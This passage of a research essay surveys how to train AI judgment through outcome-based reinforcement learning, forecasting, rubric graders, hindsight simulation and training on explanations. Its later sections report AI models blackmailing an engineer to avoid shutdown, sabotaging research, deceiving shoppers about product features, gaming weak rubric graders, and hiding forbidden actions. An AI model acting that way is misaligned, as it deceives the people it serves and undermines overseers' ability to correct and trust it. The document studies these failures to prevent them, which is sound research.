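where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage is positive whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.3 and 40% of attempts are sound, it comes to about 0.72, which is a strong push in the right direction.

Training barely favors caution when the danger is rare. If an operation fails once in 500 times without a backup and never with one, the same 40% share gives a careful agent an advantage of only about 0.03. Wen and colleagues also note that their theorem covers the training problems and doesn't guarantee that better reasoning will generalize to other problems.

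A preference for certain strategies may be what carries over to open-ended tasks. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after training, and the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16, although a larger sample might have included it.

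They then built a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. For a new task, let $M$ be the strategies that work and $S$ the ones that training on similar problems favored most. If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, the chance of picking a working strategy afterwards is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose an agent asked for a migration starts writing the script at once 70% of the time, first searches for other programs that use the old column 20% of the time, and asks the database's owner 10% of the time. Only searching or asking would protect the mailing job, so the agent starts with a 30% chance of acting well. If earlier training favored both writing at once and searching, the agent stops asking, and its chance of acting well falls to 0.2/0.9, or 22%. If training favored only writing at once, that chance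 falls to zero. If training favored searching and asking, it rises to 100%. The real process is messier, but the example shows why training can help one open-ended task and harm another without teaching the model anything new about either.

A model must also carry out the strategy it picks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks and tested them on mathematics. A preference for analyzing a problem's structure transferred, but the models still needed practice in mathematics to carry out the steps well. By analogy, a coding agent might learn the general habit of looking for dependencies without learning where companies tend to hide them. The habit may also be shallow. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* reports that RLVR raised scores on two combinatorial problems, one of them about scheduling activities, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb.

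### Learning from a few imperfect scores

If judgment is latent in pretrained models, the practical problem is to bring it out with the few, unreliable scores that people can supply. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested RLVR on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three such conditions: very few problems, wrong answers in the answer key, and substitute rewards that a model can generate without a key.

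A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only eight mathematics problems gained 32.1 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on a set of hard science questions. A larger Llama model, also trained on eight problems, gained 10.8 and 3.9 points. The Llama model learned to solve its training problems in 55 steps, compared with 170 for the Qwen model, but it had mostly memorized them.

Models whose written reasoning supported their answers before reinforcement learning began were more likely to succeed. Producing varied answers did not help by itself. Pretraining also mattered. Qwen models learned well from little data in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered heavily, but not in graph puzzles. When half or more of the training answers were wrong, Qwen generalized worse on graph puzzles and Llama on mathematics.

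Rahman and colleagues got the weaker model, a Llama model, to generalize under all three conditions by fine-tuning it on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not achieve this. Extra pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect.

This gives some support to Toner's guess that small hand-made datasets could make models good at much more than mathematics and code. Training data for judgment would have all three problems at once, and pretraining includes a lot of writing about decisions. A developer might therefore do well to start with examples that explain why a decision was good, and only then reward good decisions.

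But every domain in the study had exact answers. Because Rahman and colleagues knew the correct labels, they could choose how many to corrupt and measure whether the model had learned anything. A developer who asked experts to label a thousand business decisions would not know whether a tenth or half of the labels were wrong.

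## Forecasting as training in foresight

Forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the idea that RLVR must neglect foresight. Predicting events is a kind of foresight, and anyone can check a forecast against what happened, unlike an expert's verdict on a business decision. If someone asks in June who will be prime minister of Ukraine on July 17, everyone will agree on the answer by July 18.

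### Making practice questions from old news

Waiting for events would make training very slow, so most developers use events that have already happened but occurred after the model's training data ends, so that the model hasn't learned their outcomes. The developer gives the model only articles from before a chosen date, asks for a probability, and immediately scores it against the known outcome.

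In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles. One model read about 248,000 articles and wrote three questions from each. A second model threw out questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one per article and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. After further filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 drafts remained. The answers are mostly names and places. Chandak and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets half of them right, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

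Replaying old news also helps with the problem that nobody observes what a different decision would have led to. A forecast made after the event can't change it, so the same outcome can be used to score eight forecasts, or forecasts from eight dates.

But replay works only over short periods. To practice forecasting ten years ahead without having seen the result, a model would need to have no training data from the last ten years. Current models' training data covers most of that period, so for long-range questions a developer still has to wait for the outcomes.

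### Leaked answers

Replay fails if the model has access to the outcome, because it can then score well without forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The material supplied with the question may contain later information, or the model's pretraining data may have included the outcome.

Leaks are hard to stop because publishers update old articles and later events affect how search engines rank pages, so a search restricted to earlier dates can still reveal the result. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and withheld everything from the last month before the answer was known. When they trained the model without first removing from the questions any clues that revealed the answer, it got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for those clues.

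In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They used each training question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues also dealt with a less obvious leak by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. In June, the question "Will the minister resign before December?" can have an answer only if the minister has already resigned. A researcher who collects answered questions in June will therefore find that the answer to nearly all questions of this kind is "yes", and a model could learn that pattern instead of learning about ministers.

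### Why the reward favors honesty, and how training can undo it

For a yes/no question, the reward is the negative Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model states and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. As with RLCR's penalty on stated confidence, the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If the true probability is 30%, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 30% and −0.30 for stating 0%.

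A forecast of 0% scores better than the honest forecast of 30% in the 70% of cases where the event doesn't happen. The honest forecast has the higher expected reward only because the 0% forecast scores so much worse in the other 30% of cases, when it gets −1 and the honest forecast gets −0.49. GRPO removes this information about the size of the difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

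Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and half the attempts in a group forecast 30% while the other half forecast 0%. If each attempt's advantage is its Brier-score reward minus the group's mean, the 0% forecasts get +0.045 when the event doesn't happen and −0.255 when it does. Their expected advantage is −0.045, so training favors the honest forecast of 30%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes those advantages to +1 and −1. The expected advantage becomes +0.4, so training favors the false certainty of 0%.

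Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version for questions with any number of possible outcomes. With large groups, the division makes training behave as if the true chance of outcome $k$ were proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the real chance and $\sigma_k$ is how much the attempts' scores would vary if outcome $k$ happened (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). In the example, this changes a true chance of 30% into a target of about 7%.

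When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with the standard method, 39.3% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share of such extreme forecasts was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are sometimes right, so Ye and colleagues ran a better test, comparing pairs of training runs that differed only in this step. The division made the probabilities worse, but the model's top choice was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

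### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model and gave it recent headlines with each question. Training on 10,000 Polymarket questions lowered its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 on 1,265 later questions. Adding 100,000 machine-written questions and combining seven forecasts per question lowered it further to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger, scored 0.202. The market price scored 0.151, so the whole procedure closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market.

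Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that must give both an answer and a probability. They added a bonus for being right to RLCR's reward, because without it the model explored too little on hard questions. This was probably because RLCR's reward gives so little for unlikely answers. If the best available answer has a 5% chance of being right, giving it with 5% confidence earns only 0.0025 on average, hardly more than giving no serious answer. The bonus adds an average of 0.05 and doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. On events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

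In both cases the developers selected the news for the model. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead had models search the live web, then waited for the outcomes. At eight each evening, the system issued 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be 84 to 85°F, and the model made four forecasts for each. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, assigned the rewards and updated the model. After eight days, three small models had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

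This shows that a model can learn from delayed outcomes, at least when the delay is one day. But relying on delayed outcomes also meant losing data, because the system discarded the roughly 36% of questions that had no answer when it checked. Late reports and postponed events caused many of these gaps, so the training data overrepresent events that happened and were reported on time. The models could also look up prediction market odds, so they may have partly learned to find other people's forecasts.

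Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet, from October 2026, trains an agent built on the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air to forecast the same event on several dates, each time searching only the articles available by then. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 exercises. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so the numbers run higher than in Turtel and colleagues' tests. On events from March to May 2026, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on just one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most when the outcome was more than two weeks away.

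To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version of the model had found. They then had both versions forecast from each set of articles, without searching for more. Lower scores are better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found by the original | Articles found by the trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

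Better searching accounts for about 0.015 of the improvement and better use of the evidence for about 0.06. Part of the second gain comes from better default forecasts, since the trained model also did better without any articles. But its lead grew when it had articles, so it had apparently also learned something about weighing evidence.

One variant could keep a notebook from one date to the next, and it did slightly worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the training rewarded each date separately, so the model received no reward for writing a note that helped a later forecast.

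### The dispute over parity with the best humans

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly beaten most others in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them on questions that are still open when the forecasts are submitted. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system was Cassi AI's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result like Cassi's about 41% of the time. The institute considers this better evidence of parity than of AI superiority. Parity came a little sooner than the institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected. It had extrapolated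 to November 2026, with a range of nearly two years.

Half of the benchmark's questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as stock prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

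A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems answered different, later questions, and the institute adjusted statistically for difficulty. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompts, with which its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994.

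*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for multiple testing.

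That is a serious problem for anyone who reads a high market score as a sign of independent judgment, but it doesn't show that people are ahead. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and only their median and Cassi's entry came close to beating those prices.

Newer results address the complaint about the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance, though the professionals still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the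 Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August a bot was leading the separate Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now roughly level. I doubt that the institute's new round with superforecasters, planned for fall 2026, will change that by much. Both groups are less reliable on longer and stranger questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one. One miss at 5% proves little, but underestimating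 progress every year suggests that forecasters lack good cues for this subject.

### Outcome training or better general models

Much of this rise probably came from something other than training on outcomes. The institute's earlier update shows general models improving without any special forecasting procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.117, and a version of Grok had 0.102 a year later. Cassi's system gets its results by combining several models, breaking questions into parts, and searching for recent information. These methods clearly help, since Metaculus found in spring 2026 that, for the first time, none of the models it runs with a single standard prompt made the top ten. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

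Ye and colleagues offer the best controlled comparison, since they tried several approaches on the same model.

| System | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, no forecasting training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| With a forecasting procedure called BLF, no training | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| With OpenForecaster's training | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| With AlphaBet's training | 0.626 | 0.528 |
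| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

AlphaBet's training beat the procedure on both benchmarks, so outcome training contributes something that better organization alone doesn't. OpenForecaster's training helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, perhaps because the model was trained on articles it hadn't found itself. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast after training, compared with 12.4 for the original model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Ye and colleagues didn't train on forecasting, did at least as well as AlphaBet. Outcome training can apparently substitute for a stronger model when a developer has a weak one.

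Nobody outside the companies can tell how much training on forecasting contributes to the performance of the best systems. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, combines commercial models with ones it trained itself, and the developers of general models may also have included forecasting questions in their training.

If forecasting improved mostly because general models improved, and those models had trained heavily on mathematics and code, then practice on checkable tasks may have improved foresight more than the small experiments on transfer suggest. Better pretraining and better search could also explain the improvement, so it is weak evidence for transfer. But it does count against the view that foresight would not improve as models learned to program.

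### From predicting to acting

To decide well, a person has to forecast what will happen, predict what would happen if they acted, and judge whether that would be worth it. Training on resolved forecasting questions develops these three abilities very unequally.

Suppose a forecasting model learns from the records of 2,000 database migrations, some of which engineers first rehearsed on a copy of the database. Suppose also that rehearsal halves the risk for every kind of migration.

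| Migrations | Rehearsed | Not rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 180 of 900 failed (20%) | 40 of 100 failed (40%) |
| Simple | 1 of 100 failed (1%) | 18 of 900 failed (2%) |
| All | 181 of 1,000 failed (18%) | 58 of 1,000 failed (6%) |

Engineers mostly rehearse the migrations they are worried about. A model whose only input is whether a migration was rehearsed gets the best possible Brier score by forecasting an 18% chance of failure for rehearsed migrations and 6% for the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who used them to decide whether to rehearse would always skip the rehearsal, which is the wrong choice.

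Alexander makes the same point about elections and the economy, and distinguishes conditional forecasts (how likely is a recession if this party wins?) from causal ones (would its victory cause a recession?). AI systems did significantly worse even on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November essay. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

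More information can turn a conditional forecast into something close to a causal one. Once the model is given data on which migrations are risky, its forecasts show the benefit of rehearsing. At least one company does something like this by having its system forecast many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on knowing every circumstance that influenced both the choice and the result.

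Experiments are a more reliable source of evidence about cause and effect. If engineers choose at random which migrations to rehearse, the difference in failure rates between the two groups measures the effect of rehearsal. Randomized trials of drugs and policies regularly produce this kind of evidence, so a developer could ask a model to predict their results before publication and reward it in the usual way. This would train the model to foresee the effects of interventions, but only those that someone was able and willing to randomize. The institute is also using a strategy game, Freeciv, in which a researcher can reload a saved game and change one thing, though this measures foresight about a simulated world.

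The reward can also be distorted when people act on a forecast and change the outcome. Suppose a deployed model gives a 90% chance that the mailing job will fail next Tuesday, and an engineer reads the warning and fixes the job. The job runs, and the model scores −0.81. If everyone had ignored the warning, the job would have failed and the model would have scored −0.01. Training on these scores would penalize useful warnings. Replayed questions avoid this problem because nobody could have acted on the forecast. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the field's unsolved problems.

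Training also starts from a question someone else has asked. The agent in charge of the migration must think of the mailing job before it can estimate the chance of breaking it. Open-ended questions like Chandak and colleagues' partly address this, since a model has to come up with candidates to answer "Which job will fail after the change?" But the wording still reveals that something will fail. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that no benchmark tests whether a system can work out which questions are worth asking, and reported that frontier models did this poorly in Good Judgment's own trials.

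Deciding whether an action is worth taking requires judging how bad a failure would be, which outcomes alone don't show. Suppose tonight's migration has a 5% chance of failing, and waiting a week would mean losing one unit of business. If a newsletter company would lose 5 units in a failure, its expected loss is 0.25, so it should migrate tonight. If a hospital would lose 500 units, its expected loss is 25, so it should wait. Both have the same forecast, and its Brier score will be the same whatever they decide.

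The Brier score gives little weight to the risks that matter most in irreversible decisions. Stating 0% when the true risk is 1% worsens a forecaster's score by an average of 0.0001 per question. Stating 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. In an irreversible decision, the first error may be far worse, because it leaves a possible disaster out of the calculation.

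Trading is a partial exception. A trader's profit measures the decision as well as the forecast, on a scale that everyone involved accepts, so a developer could reward profitable trades directly. Even in trading, though, predicting well and making profitable decisions are different abilities. Xu and colleagues cite M6, a forecasting competition that highlighted the difference. And a company deciding whether to release a tool that might be misused can't judge the value of the result by its profit.

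## Graders and simulations that stand in for real outcomes

A developer who can't wait for a decision's result needs another way to score it. Another model can grade the advice against written criteria, or a simulator can estimate where the advice would lead. The developer can also score old advice once some of its results are known, or skip scoring and train the model on explanations of good decisions.

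### Scoring advice against a list

Suppose a bakery owner asks a model whether to spend all the bakery's savings on a five-year lease for a second shop. Before a model can be trained on this question with a rubric, a person or another model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight, positive for things a good answer does and negative for faults.

The table compares two answers. The short one advises against committing all the savings and asks about the lease. The long one covers everything on the list but calculates the break-even point from a rent the model made up.

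| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises keeping a cash reserve | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Works out the sales needed to break even | 4 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether the owner can end the lease early | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the main risks | 3 | No | Yes |
| Presents an invented figure as fact | −5 | No | Yes |

A grading model decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines its decisions into a score:

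$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns points for the good features it has and the faults it avoids. The short answer scores 13/20, or 0.65, and the long one scores 15/20, or 0.75. If the grader misses the invented rent, the long answer scores 1.

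Training then proceeds as it would with a verifier, so it reinforces the long answer. Rubrics improve on a reward model's single number because they give partial credit, and a developer can see which criterion an answer failed and rewrite that criterion. But the score doesn't depend on whether the second shop would survive. If the town's largest employer is about to close and no criterion mentions local demand, an answer gets no credit for raising the problem.

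### When the grader is wrong, and when the list is wrong

The long answer can win because the grader missed a fault or because the list gave the fault too little weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a single grading model to supply the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later checked the answers but did not influence the training.

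*Verifier failure* means that the training grader gives credit for a criterion that the panel judges unmet. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run and from 63% to 75% over the science run. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in the same way.

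A better grader helped a lot. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, compared with 83% in medicine and 76% in science for GPT-4o-mini. With the better grader, the share of new credit that was wrong stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The models also differed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the better grader improved until the end.

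The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. In 36% of 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. In the bakery example, a grader might give credit for a break-even calculation because the answer contains the words "break even".

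Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run it tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

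*Rubric-design limitations* are harder to fix. The panel compared answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

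The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they had the budget for only one training run per setup. But the explanation is plausible, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. HealthBench's human-written criteria have a similar but smaller imbalance (76.1% to 22.5%).

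That bias is particularly bad for judgment. Good advice often depends on leaving out a weak argument, declining to give a number or recommending that someone do nothing, and these choices earn little credit under this kind of rubric.

An incomplete rubric can still be useful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that leaving criteria out makes results worse only gradually, whereas reversing their meaning cut scores in one experiment from 23.4 to 2.9. This is more reassuring about average quality than about a decision like the bakery's, where the one missing criterion may be the one that matters.

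Researchers are also getting better at detecting reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader and study how it leads to hacking. It also presents an automated system that detects the hacking from the model's attempts.

### Judging advice after a simulated result

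Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. If a model assures a bakery owner that a second shop will pay for itself, the owner may believe it and give the conversation five stars, so training on such ratings rewards optimism.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until after a simulated outcome. A chatbot gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and a simulator generates the result. A rater then compares the conversation with another one, and training uses these comparisons much like ordinary human preferences.

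The difference between the two kinds of rating is easy to write down:

$$V_{\text{on sight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

- $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation.
- $s$ is the state of the world, such as how many customers a second shop would attract.
- $U(s,z)$ is how well things turn out for the user, given that world and what the user decides to do.
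- $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation.
- $P$ is what the simulator's model of the world predicts.

Advice affects both values by changing what the user does. But a chatbot can also raise the on-sight value by making the user too hopeful, which changes $b$. Developers can prevent this hope from affecting $P$ by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

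Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the simulator and the rater. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a $500 television when a $400 one was also suitable scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

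As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings rose while its real scores fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer the truth.

The team then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
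| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots before they learned how their decisions turned out. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions turned out. This is strong evidence against training a model to give advice based on how much people like the advice. Hindsight training also improved performance on some other tasks. It raised a model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, although all the training conversations were about shopping.

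The shop was easy to simulate, though, because whether a television has 8K resolution follows from a table of features. To simulate the bakery's second shop, a model would have to predict rents, staff and customers over five years. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple query to a simulator may not capture processes with many stages.

They also argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. That is right about deception, but a mistaken simulator can still teach bad judgment. Suppose that a successful second shop would gain the owner 5 units and a failed one would lose 10. If the real risk of failure is 40%, opening it is worth

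$$0.6\times5-0.4\times10=-1$$

on average. If the simulator puts the risk at 20%, opening the shop appears to be worth +2, and training will favor advice to sign the lease. The model could be completely sincere and still ruin a lot of bakeries.

The simulator doesn't have to be exactly right. Opening the shop breaks even at a failure risk of one third, so any estimate above that leads to the right advice here. When a failure would do far more damage, the threshold is much lower, and a simulator would have to distinguish a risk of, say, one in 500 from one in 5,000. The simulator also has to include whatever might go wrong.

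### Going back to the advice six months later

Some advice that nobody can grade today will be fairly easy to grade in six months. For example, a strategy memo might recommend opening a second shop, predict its monthly sales, and warn that the original shop may lose its best baker. Six months later, the owner has sales figures and knows whether the baker left, so a reviewer can check the predictions and assess whether the reasoning held up.

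Developers already receive some feedback of this kind, because users come back weeks later with complaints or further questions. An assistant could collect more by suggesting a date to check what worked. Unlike training on resolved news events, this feedback would cover private decisions and what happened when people followed the model's advice.

The resulting data would have large gaps. Of a thousand people who received a memo, perhaps three hundred would follow it and one hundred would report back. An owner whose business had failed might not bother to reply, or might be the most eager to. The developer also wouldn't learn how the advice would have worked for the seven hundred who didn't follow it. People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result, so reckless advice that happened to work would probably get a good review. Scoring the memo's individual predictions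 reduces this problem, but a model can then protect its score by making only safe or vague predictions.

Delayed reviews also arrive too slowly to guide thousands of training rounds, but they may be more useful for choosing among faster graders. A developer could record the scores that several rubrics and simulators gave each memo on the day the model wrote it, then see which scores best matched the reviews six months later. This needs relatively little data. With 400 reviews, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, small enough to distinguish a grader whose scores correlate with the reviews at 0.3 from one whose scores correlate at 0.1. The developer could then use the better grader for millions of attempts.

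The comparison would need to be repeated regularly, because a grader that predicts success accurately before training may stop doing so once a model has learned to exploit it. For some advice, waiting for results doesn't help show whether it was good. For example, two years after a laboratory chooses a research program, experts may still disagree about whether it was worth pursuing.

### Teaching reasons instead of scoring results

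Training on explanations does not require an outcome. The best evidence for this method is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of why its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

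Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it on several sets of written examples.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in its responses | About 30 million | 3% |
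| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About zero |

Training on thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation as the test made only a modest difference, but adding the reasons for the behavior made a large difference. The most efficient training set barely resembled the test. It consisted of ordinary conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model acted on its own and used tools.

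Claude itself wrote the dilemmas and drafted the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document describing the values and behavior it wants from its models. When the team left out the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no training. A model can apparently write better advice than it would give by default if it revises its work against a good statement of principles, and training can then make that advice its default.

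Training on near copies of the tests also made the tests worse at detecting remaining problems, because it improved the test results without reducing misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents influence what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles their earlier training documents described. A good action is usually consistent with several reasons, and the documents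 seem to determine which of them the model learns.

These results support the hope that a few well-chosen examples can bring out judgment a model already has. But they concern only one part of judgment. The agent in the blackmail test has all the facts it needs, and blackmail is plainly wrong, so the test requires very little foresight. Similar training might teach an agent to consult the database's owner before a risky migration, but the agent wouldn't learn from it that the mailing job exists. Kutasov and colleagues don't regard their methods as a substitute for good reinforcement learning, or expect them to prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage it.

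Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. According to the update, Claude and other AI systems had hacked real targets and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

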